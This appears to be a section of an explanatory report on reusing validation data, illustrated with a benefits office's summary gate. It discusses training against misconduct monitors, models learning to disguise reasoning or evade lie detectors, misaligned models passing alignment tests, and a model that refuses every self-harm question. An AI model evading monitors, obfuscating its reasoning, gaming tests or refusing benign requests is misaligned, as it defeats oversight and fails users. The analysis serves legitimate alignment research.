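Dwork and her co-authors also proposed a remedy, the reusable holdout. Their co-author Feldman (2015), in *Big Idea To Avoid Overfitting*, explains it through two ideas: validation should reveal nothing about the held-out data, and every validation result should include a little noise. The Thresholdout algorithm puts both into practice. Analysts have full access to one set of cases, which for the office would be its tuning data. They never see the held-out set, and can only send queries to software that holds it. The software also needs a tolerance, a noise rate and a budget. (The tolerance is the "threshold" in the algorithm's name and has nothing to do with the gate's threshold.)

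1. The office submits a query, such as the pass rate with the gate set to 80, and the software computes the answer on both sets.
2. The software compares the gap between the two answers with the tolerance, after adding random noise to the comparison.
3. If the gap is within the noisy tolerance, the software returns the answer from the tuning data. The office learns only that the two sets roughly agree.
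4. If the gap is larger, the software returns the held-out answer with fresh noise added, and takes one unit off the budget.
5. When the budget reaches zero, the software stops answering.

With a tolerance of four points, the software would normally report 85% for a gate that passes 85% of summaries on the tuning data and 84% on the held-out data. If the office then adds a dozen special rules and the figures become 91% and 83%, the software would report something close to 83% and deduct from the budget. The office learns that its special rules fit chance patterns in the tuning data, but it learns very little about the held-out files.

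The noise protects the held-out set because one file in 500 can move a pass rate by at most 0.2 points, and larger noise hides that change. The proof relies on *differential privacy*, a guarantee that replacing any one file barely changes the probability of any output. If the outputs barely depend on any single file, a gate chosen from them can't be closely fitted to those files. In the voting example, adding noise with a standard deviation of ten points to each result would lower the 100-rule vote from 64% to about 53% on the same files, because staff would often keep a rule they should have reversed.

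*The Generic Holdout* says the improvement is from linearly many queries to quadratically many, so doubling the data allows about four times as many queries. Hardt and Ullman had already found that going beyond a quadratic number is hard, and Dwork, Feldman and colleagues showed in *Guilt-Free Interactive Data Analysis* that this number can be reached. The budget is also useful for governance, because the algorithm could warn users when they are exhausting a dataset's validity, as a University of Pennsylvania announcement, *New algorithm aimed at combating science's reproducibility problem* (2015), suggests.

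Thresholdout allows repeated use of validation data with a mathematical guarantee, which is an argument against a total ban on consulting it more than once. But it also supports the reasoning behind the ban, since it keeps the held-out score trustworthy by hiding most of it from the people making the choices. It would probably not help the benefits office much, because hiding one file's 0.2-point contribution well might take about two points of noise, and the scores of neighbouring thresholds may differ by less than that.

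### Revising the threshold every month

Suppose the office reserves 500 files and rescores them each month under the current gate. It moves the threshold up or down depending on the result, and reports the new mean to the board. If each result is only "better" or "worse", the twelve results in a year can form 4,096 different sequences.

However, a threshold in whole points from 0 to 100 has only 101 possible values, so all these sequences lead to at most 101 different gates. The limit for a list of 101, about 3.0 standard errors, therefore applies however the office searches. If the scores of released summaries have a standard deviation of eight points, the standard error of their mean is 0.36 and the expected inflation is at most about 1.1 points, so the true mean behind the reported 87 might be about 86.

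The statistical argument against reuse is therefore fairly weak for a single threshold, but it becomes stronger as the office adds settings. Twenty optional rules about which files always go to a human, each on or off, turn 101 thresholds into about 106 million possible gates and double the limit to 2.2 points. If staff can keep inventing rules, as in the voting example, counting the possible gates no longer gives a useful limit.

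The office could also avoid the problem by drawing new files every month. The alignment literature contains an argument that would hold even with unlimited files, which is what anyone who still wants to keep the metric out of tuning needs.

### A detector that nobody trains on

In a 2026 online debate, participants argued about whether developers should train language models against *monitors*, tools that check a model's behaviour, written reasoning or internal activity for signs of misconduct. Training against a monitor means penalising the model when the monitor flags it. One commenter accepted that all training relies on some proxy for good behaviour, but insisted that developers keep at least one detector and never train on it or anything like it. Another considered a measure kept out of training so basic to machine learning that developers who give it up should consider themselves in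 an emergency.

Suppose an agent could pick up any of 100 bad habits, and a monitor can detect 90 of them. Training against the monitor removes those 90 and does nothing about the other ten. The monitor then finds no misconduct, even on a million new files, whether or not the agent has any of those ten habits.

A second detector that misses an unrelated 10% of habits would still catch about nine of the remaining ten. If it misses the same habits as the first, it would catch none of them, which is why the first commenter's ban extends to similar detectors. A second judge model built on the same language model and given similar instructions would probably be too similar to count as untouched. Participants on both sides acknowledged that it is hard to check how much two detectors' failures overlap.

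One opponent, who thought that training on several strong and varied proxies might be safe, pointed out that parents rarely avoid teaching a child good behaviour in some situations just to test the child there. This suggests that a held-out test is perhaps less essential for values than for ordinary machine learning. The analogy is only partly convincing, because parents usually do get some held-out evidence when teachers and neighbours tell them about situations in which they never coached the child.

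A related worry was that developers would gradually lose a way to detect serious misconduct, and for ordinary reasons. If they adjust a model's written reasoning to improve the product, they may later find that the reasoning no longer reveals such misconduct. Similarly, an engineer in the benefits office might paste the caseworkers' checklist of important facts into the agent's instructions. The summaries may well improve, and the change may even be the right decision, but a high fact count would then be much weaker evidence of fidelity.

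### From a training penalty to an alarm

*Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (Hubinger, 2025) argues that models will get better at appearing well behaved, and that developers should therefore invest in interpretability tools, which examine a model's internal computations. In the discussion under the essay, a commenter asked whether using such tools as a feedback signal would lead models to disguise those computations. Someone else suggested that developers could instead roll a model back to an earlier version when a tool finds a problem. The first commenter replied that this is also a form of training on the tool's output, and ranked a range of possible responses from the most pressure towards concealment to the least. This ranking is often useful for thinking about tuning as well.

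| Use of the detector | Equivalent in the benefits office |
|---|---|
| Make its output a term in the loss, the quantity that training minimises | Developers train the agent to raise the judge model's score |
| Hill-climb on it outside training, keeping whatever changes improve the result | Staff compare thresholds and keep the one with the highest score |
| When it fires, work out the cause and change the training to fix that | Caseworkers read the bad summaries, find out what went wrong, and engineers repair it |
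| When it fires, stop altogether, and return years later with a different approach | The office withdraws the agent and goes back to reading files |

The commenter would develop many techniques and train on almost none of them, unless there were very many and their failures were not strongly correlated. Developers could hill-climb on some of the rest, but should reserve the best ones for warning them if alignment is failing.

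Choosing a governance setting by its score belongs in the second row, because the office searches for a better result without altering the agent's internal values. This pressure differs from the one that worried the commenter, since a threshold can't learn to disguise anything. Selecting by score can still mislead the office without any concealment, because a judge model that overrates the agent's prose will lead it to set the threshold too low.

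Under the commenter's policy, the office's staff could tune the gate on the judge model's score, as long as they keep the fact count out of the search and use that count to certify the gate. An office can also move up the table without noticing if engineers later train the agent on drafts that passed the gate. The judge model's score then becomes part of the training signal, even though the team that set the threshold never chose this.

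### What a reserved metric may decide

One objection is that a metric is useless if it never affects a decision. The commenter similarly sees no reason to build an oversight technique that nobody will act on. But acting on a metric always involves some selection. If the board rejects every gate that fails the fact count, the gates in use are those that passed, and some of them passed by luck.

People who hold this view can reply that the metric may be used to stop a gate but not to choose one. The board can use the fact count to refuse approval, withdraw a running gate, or order an investigation. Staff can't use it to rank thresholds, and the board doesn't tell them how close a rejected gate came to passing. Each check then reveals at most one bit of information, and the board can count the checks. If 10% of unsound gates pass at the first attempt and attempts are independent, 19% will have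 passed by the second and 27% by the third. To keep the total at 10% over three attempts, the board would need a pass mark that only about 3.5% of unsound gates reach each time.

Staff can't tell what to repair from a bare "fail", so the board will sometimes have to let caseworkers read the rejected summaries. They might find that the agent overlooks deadlines in scanned letters, and engineers could fix the scanning. This use of the metric belongs in the third row of the table and seems reasonable, as long as the office treats those files as tuning data from then on and draws new ones for the next check. The metric also loses a little value, because the engineers now know one of the things it detects.

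A harder objection to answer is that the rule can withhold the information needed to fix a problem. In a reply to a critic, Hubinger considers it plausible that developers will be able to detect misalignment reliably but have no good way to fix it except by training against the signal that revealed it, "thus risking Goodharting it". The office could face a similar problem if only the fact count detects missing deadlines. Tuning on the judge model's score would then never produce a gate that catches missing deadlines, and the board would keep rejecting gates while withholding the information that could improve them.

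That trade may be right when approving a bad system is much worse than having none. It is harder to defend for the benefits office if caseworkers meanwhile decide appeals from summaries that no gate has checked. The office could instead tune on the fact count and pay for a different reserved metric, perhaps by having caseworkers decide a sample of appeals twice, once from the summary and once from the whole file.

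## The view that the score may be used to choose settings

An office that refuses to tune on any score it trusts has to either guess or tune on a worse score. Two arguments support a less strict rule. The first is that choosing among finished systems by their scores damages the score much less than training a system to score well does. The second is that, even if the score is damaged, a better system can be worth a less informative score. An office could accept either argument and reject the other.

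### Retrying until a model passes

Matt MacDermott gave an example in 2025 that clearly separates selection from training. *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?*, the essay behind the 2026 debate about monitors, also recounts it. A developer has a list of ideas for training an *aligned* model, meaning one that has the goals its developers intended. Only 10% of the ideas work. The developer also has a test that 90% of aligned models and 10% of misaligned models pass. The test is easy to fool, because a small change to any misaligned model that fails would make it pass while leaving it misaligned.

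If the developer adds a penalty for failing the test to the training loss, training would probably turn each misaligned model that would have failed into a similar one that passes. Nearly every model would then pass, and about 10% of them would be aligned, as before. MacDermott considers this outcome likely but not proven, since nobody can be sure how the penalty changes the path training takes.

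Now suppose the developer leaves the test out of training. The developer tests each finished model, throws it away if it fails, and trains another using a random idea from the list. Out of every 100 ideas, ten produce aligned models, of which nine pass. The other 90 produce misaligned models, of which nine also pass. Since 18 of every 100 models pass, the developer needs 5.6 attempts on average to get one that does, and that model is aligned half the time.

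The number of attempts doesn't affect the 50%. Each attempt has an 82% chance of failing, so the chance that the search ends at attempt n with an aligned model is 0.82ⁿ⁻¹ × 0.09, and the chance that it ends there with a misaligned model is the same. The earlier failures multiply both chances by the same factor, so the ratio between them doesn't depend on n. Random retrying discards some models without changing how the developer makes them, so it preserves the probability that a passing model is aligned.

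MacDermott also gives an everyday example. Someone wants to give a million pounds to a French speaker, and tests people by asking them to translate a sentence. If she stops passers-by at random, the first person who succeeds very likely speaks French. But if she first puts up a poster announcing the prize and the sentence, people who speak no French can look up the translation before they reach her, so a correct answer is almost no evidence that someone speaks French.

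MacDermott calls the retrying "validation", as is usual in machine learning. This report calls it tuning, because the score decides which candidate survives, and the cases behind that score are tuning data. His argument would therefore support staff who choose a gate by its score, but not staff who present the winning score as proof that the gate works. The surviving model has passed the test by definition, so its pass adds nothing to what the calculation already includes. The 50% comes from the base rate and the test's two error rates, and the developer has to learn all three from another source.

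### What the 50% depends on

MacDermott concedes that the result is much worse if aligned models are rare and the test is weak. If 1% of ideas work and aligned models are only twice as likely to pass as misaligned ones, retrying raises the chance of an aligned model from 1% to 2%. Several weak tests can make up for not having a strong one if their errors are independent. Seven independent tests of this quality would multiply the odds by 2⁷ = 128 and raise the chance from 1% to 56%, though the developer would need many more attempts to find a model that passes all seven.

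He also concedes that people rarely retry at random. They use earlier scores to decide what to try next, and they usually continue past the first pass because they want the highest score they can get. This can overfit to the test, but he thinks that in practice it does so far less than training. In an earlier exchange, a critic compared guided search to an evolutionary algorithm, which follows no gradient but can still exploit a flawed test. The reply was that someone tuning an image classifier could in principle memorise the tuning data through its scores alone, but would need a ridiculous number of trials. That is plausible for a classifier with thousands of tuning images, but less reassuring for an office with a few hundred files and staff who can keep inventing rules.

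A more serious problem is that real ideas tend to succeed or fail together. One reader of MacDermott's example expected that either alignment is fairly easy and many ideas will work, or it is hard and almost none will. *When is it better to train on the alignment proxy*, a reply to MacDermott, gives some reasons for this. The ideas all come from the same community, sometimes from the same few people, and two training runs that differ in a few settings may look almost identical to an outsider. When one idea fails a test, the next is therefore less likely to work too.

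In the extreme case, there is a 10% chance that every idea works and a 90% chance that none does. If the first model passes, the chance that it is aligned is still 50%. If the first model fails and the second passes, that pair of results is equally likely for aligned models (0.1 × 0.9) and misaligned ones (0.9 × 0.1), so the chance is back to 10%. If two fail before the third passes, the chance is about 1%.

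This explains why nine attempts weakened the evidence so much in the earlier oversight board example. That office either could build sound gates or couldn't, so its nine designs were either all sound or all unsound. For MacDermott's developer, each attempt is sound or unsound independently of the others. Real offices are presumably somewhere in between, but nine thresholds on one gate share an agent and a judge model, so they are probably close to the fully correlated case. A board that learns a gate has passed should therefore ask how many failed before it.

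MacDermott accepts that retrying only helps if some ideas work and others don't. He doubts that every idea would work even if alignment turns out to be easy, so he expects testing to be useful in that case too.

### How far selection moves a system

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook on training models with human preferences, offers some support for the claim that selection is milder. It compares two ways of getting high-scoring outputs. Reinforcement learning changes the model's parameters, while *best-of-n* selection samples n outputs from the unchanged model and keeps the highest-scoring one. The book reports that common reinforcement learning methods move the output probabilities much further from where they started than best-of-n does, as measured by KL distance.

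The distance for best-of-n is at most ln n − (n − 1)/n, which is about 2.0 for 20 candidates and 5.9 for 1,000. So adding many more candidates moves the outputs only moderately further.

A short distance can still greatly reduce the true reward. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) works through a small numerical model with a handful of possible outputs, in which the score overrates two outputs that are poor but initially rare. Without optimisation, the average true reward is 0.31. As n increases to 4,096, best-of-n first raises this to about 0.68 and then lowers it towards 0.10, because a large sample nearly always includes one of the rare overrated outputs. A more flexible method, which can change the probabilities of all outputs as training can, peaks at about 0.67 and later falls to 0.40. With a different flawed score, both methods lower the true reward from the start.

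This example is invented, so it can't show how often selection is the more harmful method, only that it isn't always the milder one. Which method does more harm depends on whether the candidates include a badly overrated one and whether the search is large enough to find it.

Even purely random retrying has this kind of limit. Kwa and colleagues note that their theorem about thresholds could describe an agent that picks at random among acceptable actions, which is very close to MacDermott's procedure. Retrying still preserves the conditional probability, but when errors are heavy-tailed, an extreme pass mark can make that probability no higher than the base rate.

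### Searching for the best threshold

Unlike MacDermott's developer, the benefits office scored all nine thresholds and kept the one with the highest mean, without setting a pass mark.

Suppose the office has 20 configurations to choose from, and ten of them would reach a pass mark that it fixed beforehand. Nine of those ten are sound. The tenth includes a new instruction that makes the judge model ignore omissions, so it gets the highest score. If the office tests the configurations in random order and stops at the first pass, it has a 10% chance of choosing the flawed one. If it scores all 20 and keeps the highest, it is certain to choose the flawed one.

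With ordinary noise, however, searching for the maximum score works better. If quality and error are distributed across configurations as they were across drafts in the earlier example with normal errors, stopping at the first score above 1 again gives an average quality of 0.92. Taking the highest-scoring of 20 configurations gives an average quality of 1.32, although its score also overstates its quality by an average of 1.32.

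So the office has to judge which kind of error is more likely. Searching for the maximum seems reasonable if the configurations differ only in the threshold, since no threshold can change how the judge model reads a summary. It is riskier if the search also covers the judge model's instructions. El-Mhamdi and Hoang conclude that when errors follow a power law, it may become critical to stop maximising the measure before doing so harms the goal. Stopping at a pass mark fixed in advance is a simple way to do this.

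*Data-Driven Cutoff Selection for the Patient Health Questionnaire-9 Depression Screening Tool* directly measures the error that comes from searching for the best cut-off. The questionnaire flags people for possible depression if they score at or above a cut-off. Researchers drew simulated samples from a large database, picked the cut-off that looked best in each sample, and compared its apparent accuracy with the accuracy of a cut-off of 8 in the whole database. They focused on sensitivity (the share of people with depression who are flagged) and specificity (the share of people without depression who are not flagged).

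| People in the sample | Average overstatement of sensitivity |
|---|---|
| 100 | 6.4 percentage points |
| 200 | 4.9 percentage points |
| 500 | 2.2 percentage points |
| 1,000 | 1.8 percentage points |

Specificity stayed within one percentage point of its true value on average at every sample size. Sensitivity was probably less accurate because each sample included fewer people with depression than without it, which left more room for chance. The results mostly favour tuning, since choosing one threshold by its score adds an error of only about two points with 500 or more cases, and an office could easily allow for that. But the researchers knew who had depression from a source outside the questionnaire, and the office has no such source if it checks the gate with the judge model's own score.

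The main obstacle to applying MacDermott's argument to a gate is that the gate uses the same scores it is graded on. In his example, the test evaluates a model that somebody developed without using the test. The gate uses the judge model's score to decide what to release, and the office then grades the gate by averaging those scores. Choosing a threshold therefore directly affects the gate's grade.

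Suppose the judge model's scores are unrelated to fidelity, although it always gives the same text the same score. Drafts and rewrites are equally faithful, and their scores both average 80 with a standard deviation of eight points. If the office sets the threshold to 80, the gate releases the higher-scoring half of the drafts, which average 86.4. Staff rewrite the other half, and the rewrites average 80. The gate thus raises the mean for all released summaries from 80 to 83.2, and fresh files would give the same result. Of the nine thresholds, 80 gives the highest expected mean, so a search would tend to find it.

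This gate has caused the office a great deal of rewriting without improving fidelity at all. A board with a pass mark of 82 would still approve it almost every time. In MacDermott's terms, nearly all unsound gates of this kind pass the test. He expects this result after a developer has trained on a test, although nobody here has trained anything. His argument applies much better if the office chooses thresholds by the caseworkers' fact count, because the gate doesn't use that count to select which drafts to release.

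### When a less informative test is worth having

*When is it better to train on the alignment proxy* rejects two opposite rules, that developers should always keep a good test out of training and that they should always train on it. It begins with Bayes' rule in the form of odds. For a gate that passes a test,

odds that it is sound = [P(pass | sound) / P(pass | unsound)] × odds before the test.

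The fraction in brackets is the *likelihood ratio*, which measures how well the test separates sound gates from unsound ones. The odds before the test are the *prior odds*, which depend on how the office builds its gates. MacDermott's example is mainly about the likelihood ratio, which training on the test destroys. But training or tuning on the test can also change the prior odds. To compare two ways of building a gate, the office has to multiply the prior odds by the likelihood ratio for each and see which product is larger.

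The reply was about training AI models, but the formula applies equally to gates. Suppose the office chooses its thresholds by the judge model's score and holds back the fact count to test them. Suppose also that one gate in five is sound, and that the fact count passes 90% of sound gates and 10% of unsound ones. The prior odds are 0.25 and the likelihood ratio is 9, so a gate that passes has odds of 2.25 of being sound, or a 69% chance.

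Now suppose staff use the fact count to tune settings. They find that most unsound gates fail because the judge model misses deadlines in scanned letters, so they add a setting that sends every file with a scanned letter to a human. Four gates in five are now sound, which raises the prior odds to 4. But the fact count has become a poor test because staff have adjusted every gate to do well on it. It now passes 96% of sound gates and 80% of unsound ones, so the likelihood ratio has fallen to 1.2. The final odds are 4.8, or an 83% chance that a passing gate is sound, so tuning was the better choice.

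Tuning is the worse choice if it teaches the office less about what makes a gate sound. Suppose the staff learn mainly which facts the caseworkers usually count, and choose settings that protect those facts but let other errors through. The likelihood ratio again falls to 1.2, but only two gates in five are sound, so the final odds are 0.8, or a 44% chance.

| | Fact count reserved | Tuning on it helps a lot | Tuning on it helps a little |
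|---|---|---|---|
| Sound gates before the test | 20% | 80% | 40% |
| Likelihood ratio of the test | 9 | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| Sound gates among those that pass | 69% | 83% | 44% |
| Gates built for each pass, on average | 3.8 | 1.1 | 1.2 |

Tuning reduced the likelihood ratio by a factor of 7.5 in both cases, so it helps only if it also multiplies the prior odds by more than 7.5. Here that means raising the share of sound gates from 20% to above 65%. The comparison in the reply is the same but uses logarithms, so the effects on the two factors add.

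The last row of the table matters if the office can't discard gates. Keeping the fact count in reserve gives a 69% chance of a sound gate only if the office is willing to build almost four gates on average and discard most of them. If a fixed launch date forces it to use the first gate whatever the result, that gate is sound 20% of the time without tuning and 40% of the time with tuning, even in the case where tuning helps only a little. The reply makes this point about developers who can afford only one expensive training run, for whom a warning is of limited use because they will have to go ahead anyway.

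A degraded test can also do harm. If unsound gates become more likely to pass than sound ones, the likelihood ratio drops below 1, and the office would do better to take the first gate it builds than to wait for one that passes. The reply's example is a test that rewards models for reporting few mistakes. A mostly aligned model with some small faults may be less likely to pass than a misaligned model that never reports any. The benefits office could make a similar mistake by penalising summaries that mention gaps in the file. Careful summaries mention these gaps, so the test would favour careless ones.

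According to the reply, training on a test may not always leave the developer with the base rate. Even when misaligned models that fail the test are close to ones that pass, a one-unit penalty for failing may change very little if the rest of the training objective scores the failing ones ten units higher. And a test that a finished model can easily game may still push a model towards good values early in training, before its values become hard to change. That could considerably raise the share of aligned models, even if the test is useless by the end.

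A threshold has no values to form, so this last mechanism has no close equivalent there. Tuning can increase the number of sound gates only if the list of settings includes a better one. If the judge model gives the same high scores to summaries with and without missed deadlines, no threshold will separate them, and tuning on the fact count would use up a good test for almost no benefit. The argument for tuning is stronger for settings that can send particular kinds of files to a human, as in the example with the scanned letters.

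Even when tuning is the right choice, the board may not be able to confirm it. If tuning helps a lot, 93% of gates pass the fact count, and if it helps a little, 86% pass. An office that builds one or two gates can't distinguish these rates, yet the chance that a passing gate is sound is 83% in the first case and 44% in the second. An office can use the odds formula to justify tuning on a good metric, but it will then need different evidence that the tuning worked.

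The reply suggests a way to partly avoid this trade-off. Developers can use a good test on throwaway runs to learn which of their ideas are bad, then use only the promising ones in the real run. The reply claims that this always beats retrying until something passes. The benefits office could build several trial gates, check them against the fact count, and learn which kinds of rules tend to fail before it designs the real gate. This is still tuning, and the real gate's score would still be somewhat inflated. But staff would be learning something general about rules, which is less likely to be due to luck than one threshold's success on one set of files.

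### Steering by several different scores

*Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* makes a broader case for using proxies in training. Like the commenter who wanted an untouched detector, it accepts that all training relies on some proxy for good behaviour. Current methods commonly train models to produce outputs that a human or AI judge likes. In the essay's view, these methods have made today's models fairly well aligned in some important ways, which is a sign that training on proxies has worked so far. Developers already use proxies, on this view, and the useful decision is which ones to train on and which to hold back for evaluation.

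The essay tentatively favours training on several strong proxies that fail in different ways. A model trained against one monitor can satisfy it by behaving well or by finding misconduct that the monitor misses. With several different monitors, training rewards only the misconduct that all of them miss. If there is little such misconduct and training is unlikely to find it, good behaviour may be the easiest thing for the model to learn. The essay cites a few experiments in which models evaded a single or weak monitor more readily than strong or combined ones. In *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion* (2025), for instance, models trained with one common method lied much more often when the lie detector used in training was less accurate.

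The author calls this a weak current guess and wants developers to check the safety of each design before using it. Evidence also suggests that signals can affect each other. *Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the Chain of Thought* reports that training a model only on its final outputs can also make its written reasoning look safe, so a monitor of that reasoning can become less useful even if nobody trains on it.

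The essay also suggests an alternative to a plain penalty when a monitor detects misconduct. A judge model could describe what went wrong at several levels of generality, and developers could turn that description into a principle and train the model to follow it. This is a version of the milder response described earlier, in which people find the cause of a failure and fix it.

The simplest way to choose a gate's settings using several scores is to require each setting to reach a minimum on every score. The office might use the judge model's score, a rule-based check of dates and amounts, and caseworkers' ratings of a small sample. Averaging the three would be weaker, because a very high score from a lenient judge model could offset poor ratings from the caseworkers.

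Suppose each of the three measures passes 90% of sound gates and 30% of unsound ones, and one gate in five is sound. With one measure, the likelihood ratio is 3, and a gate that passes has a 43% chance of being sound. If the three measures make independent mistakes, the ratio for a gate that passes all three is 3³ = 27, and the chance rises to 87%. The office would need to build about six gates for each one that passes all three, compared with 2.4 for a single measure. If the measures all pass and fail the same gates, the chance stays at 43%, and the two additional measures add work but no evidence.

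Proxy scores can also reduce how much expert work the office needs. *When Can Proxies Improve the Sample Complexity of Preference Learning?* (Zhu et al., 2025) considers fields such as medicine, education and law, where expert data is often scarce and proxy data plentiful. It gives sufficient conditions under which adding the proxy data provably lowers the number of expert examples a model needs to learn the true goal. The result concerns training language models, but if something similar holds for gates, the office could use the judge model's score to narrow 20 configurations to three and have caseworkers compare only those. The shortlist would have to include a good gate, and it might not if the judge model overrates the configurations that release the most omissions.

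## The view that the metric is at fault and fresh data cannot repair it

People who blame the metric consider the split between tuning and validation data secondary. Scoring on fresh files removes gains that came from luck, but the judge model still misses the same kinds of errors. The office can therefore report only the score from fresh files and still give the board a figure that is far too high.

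This objection goes further than the earlier proxy-gap calculation, which assumed an unbiased judge model. The objection is that the score may measure something other than fidelity to begin with.

### Construct validity

*Construct validity* is how well a measure captures the concept it is used to represent. This concept, or construct, is usually something that cannot be measured directly, such as fidelity, safety or depression. A measure can give almost the same result every time and still have poor construct validity, because it may consistently measure the wrong thing.

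The AI developer Anthropic applied this idea to safety testing in November 2026. According to its post *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026), people who call a model safer than its predecessor mean that it scored better on a set of evaluations someone built, and "a safety claim is only as sound as the eval behind it." In one of the post's examples, a model that refuses every question about suicide and self-harm could do well on a test that counts refusals, while failing to support anyone or direct them to human help (Ryan, *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading*).

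Suppose a developer can adjust how readily a model refuses such questions, and tries five levels of strictness on 1,000 conversations. The strictest level refuses everything and scores 100%. It will also score 100% on the next 1,000 conversations, so its selection inflation is exactly zero. The developer has chosen a setting that helps nobody in a crisis, despite making no mistakes in handling the data.

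Anthropic recommends measuring harmful answers and needless refusals together, and it reported both for its own models in its account of how it protects users' wellbeing. Claude Opus 4.5, for instance, responded appropriately to 98.6% of clearly risky requests and refused 0.075% of benign ones. A developer who required good results on both measures would reject a model that refused everything, because it would refuse every benign request.

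A score can also use the wrong unit. Business Standard's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations* describes another example from the post, in which a user gradually presents a romance scam as helping a widowed relative find a partner. Each question may look harmless, so Anthropic grades the whole conversation and fails the model if any response is inappropriate. The benefits office could make the same mistake by scoring individual sentences, because caseworkers decide appeals from whole summaries. If each sentence has an independent 98% chance of being correct, the sentence score is 98%, but only 67% of 20-sentence summaries are free of errors.

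An evaluation with the right construct and unit still needs a grader. Business Standard's report on the post notes that an AI judge may rate a harmful answer as safe because the answer includes a warning. Anthropic's *What we look for in a wellbeing evaluation*, a guide for researchers seeking grants, asks them to compare AI graders with human expert labels and report how often the two agree. It also warns against letting a model grade itself or related models.

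The guide lists 14 qualities of a good evaluation, and only two deal mainly with random variation. These are having enough test cases and repeating runs to even out differences between them. Most of the others concern what the evaluation measures and whether its scenarios resemble real use. This somewhat supports the idea that luck is the smaller problem. But the guide also recommends avoiding contamination, which can happen when test questions end up in a model's training data, so Anthropic doesn't dismiss the need to keep data separate.

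### The calibration paradox

The benefits office can at least check a summary against the file. *Protecting the System, Stranding the User* (Bhatia and Neuman, 2026) considers a harder case, in which fidelity means doing what a user wanted. It discusses gates that approve or block an AI agent's actions before they take effect. In its example, a user asks an agent to secure a rental apartment. She allows the agent to pay a holding deposit up to a set limit and to send the letting agency only the documents the agency requires.

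The gate has to decide whether each action follows the rules and whether it does what the user wanted. A program can answer the first question with a yes or no, for example by checking whether the deposit is within the limit, and anyone can confirm the answer later by looking at the payment. A system can also estimate the user's intent before it acts, but Bhatia and Neuman argue that nobody can definitively confirm that estimate afterwards, because the evidence that would settle the question is in the user's mind.

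Bhatia and Neuman call the resulting problem the *calibration paradox*. A gate that uses an intent-fidelity score needs a threshold, and calibrating it means comparing it with outcomes. Since nobody can observe the outcome that matters, developers use substitutes such as user feedback or the rate at which users accept completed tasks. They say that these substitutes measure complacency and tolerance instead. A user might accept an apartment further from work than she wanted to avoid losing the deposit.

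A little algebra shows how much tolerance can hide. Let f be the share of actions that match what users wanted, and let t be the share of mismatches that users accept anyway. If users accept every action that does match, the acceptance rate is

a = f + t(1 − f).

Suppose users accept 97% of an agent's actions. The true share of matches then depends on how tolerant they are.

| Share of mismatches that users accept | Share of actions that match their intent |
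|---|---|
| None | 97% |
| 50% | 94% |
| 80% | 85% |
| 90% | 70% |

Collecting a million more actions would make the 97% more precise but would not show which row is correct. To find out, the developer would need to know how often users accept mismatches, and that requires knowing which actions were mismatches.

But acceptance can still be good enough for choosing between thresholds. If t, the share of mismatches that users accept, stays at 80% and a stricter threshold raises the share of matches from 85% to 95%, acceptance rises from 97% to 99%. The developer sees only a fifth of the improvement but still picks the better threshold. The choice can go wrong if the threshold also changes how tolerant users are. Suppose the stricter threshold leads to so many questions that users become impatient and accept only 30% of mismatches. Acceptance then falls to 96.5%, and the developer keeps the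 worse threshold.

Bhatia and Neuman recommend that systems report the rule check and the intent estimate separately, the first as a pass or fail and the second as a score with its uncertainty stated. They also recommend that developers stop treating the intent threshold as a purely mathematical matter and base it mainly on how easily someone could reverse the action. A very high threshold isn't automatically safe, because the system would keep stopping to ask for confirmation, and people who see too many warnings learn to approve them without reading.

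They call it misleading to describe intent as "verified", citing Verifiable Intent, a standard from Mastercard and Google for purchases by AI agents. They consider its cryptography sound, since it binds the amount, the merchant and the time window. They worry that auditors and users will infer from the name that the cryptography also enforces a user's open-ended instructions, though the standard contains no such claim.

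The paradox is a strong argument against certifying a threshold on acceptance data, but a weaker one against calibration in general. Depression is also an internal state, yet researchers could still check the depression questionnaire's cut-offs against an outside source. Before an agent starts, a user could write down in detail what she wants, and someone else could then compare the result with that statement. This would miss wishes she hadn't thought of, but it wouldn't depend on how she felt about the outcome. Bhatia and Neuman may be right that no check of intent can be definitive, but some checks are much better than others.

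The benefits office is in an easier position because the file contains most of what is needed to judge whether a summary is faithful. It would face its own version of the paradox if it relied on complaints. Caseworkers mostly don't open the files, so they would rarely notice that a summary had left out a deadline, and a low complaint rate would give the board very little evidence that the summaries were faithful.

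### Deferrals that look compliant

A bank may let a language model decide which cases to approve and which to *defer* for human review. In a good deferral, the model explains what is missing and what would resolve the case. But it can also write that a case "requires further review due to the complexity of the situation", which sounds compliant but gives the reviewer no useful information.

de la Chica Rodríguez and Martí-González (2026), in *Mechanical Enforcement for LLM Governance*, tested how often this happens. They invented banking cases with a risk score, a measure of how complete the information was, and up to five regulatory flags. One language model, Llama 3.1 70B, handled them under two arrangements. In the first, the model read a written policy and interpreted it by itself. In the second, software outside the model also enforced parts of the policy. It decided some cases by fixed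 rules, for example deferring any case with completeness below 0.15, and it rejected explanations that were too short or repetitive. The researchers ran 300 cases under each arrangement in normal conditions and in three kinds of difficult conditions, or 2,400 in total.

A deferral counted as vacuous if it scored below 0.3 either for naming details of the case or for explaining why those details prevented a decision. In normal conditions, 27.3% of deferrals were vacuous with the written policy alone, compared with 7.4% with mechanical enforcement.

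This large gain comes from taking clear-cut cases away from the model, as the researchers openly report, and not from the model explaining itself better. When a fixed rule defers a case, the software fills in a template that cites the exact figures, and the researchers give every such deferral a perfect score without applying their checklist. Under mechanical enforcement, about 41% of the deferrals that the model wrote itself were still vacuous, which the researchers describe as comparable to the rate under the written policy.

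If 41% of the model's own deferrals are vacuous and the overall rate is 7.4%, the model wrote only about 18% of the deferrals (0.074 / 0.41). A bank could halve the vacuous rate to 3.7% by adjusting the rules until the model wrote 9% of them. The study didn't tune its rules this way, but a bank that tuned its completeness cut-off on this score would have a reason to defer more cases by template. The rate would also be lower on fresh cases, because the templates would get perfect scores there too.

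The study didn't measure whether human reviewers could resolve cases faster or better with a template, so giving one a high score assumes that it is useful. That assumption isn't absurd, since a template may well be more useful than a vague paragraph. One template printed in the study would get at most 0.70 for specificity under the study's own checklist, because it mentions no flag, counterparty, jurisdiction or amount.

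The checklist that scores the model's own text is easy to fool. It adds points for things like a numeric value, a causal phrase such as "due to" or a length of more than 30 words. The researchers' example of a vacuous deferral scores 0.25 for specificity and 0.45 for explanation. Adding a word like "specifically" would raise its specificity score by 0.10 to 0.35, and the deferral would no longer count as vacuous. The researchers built this measure to catch a model that satisfies the form of a policy without its intent, but a model could pass it with superficial changes to its wording.

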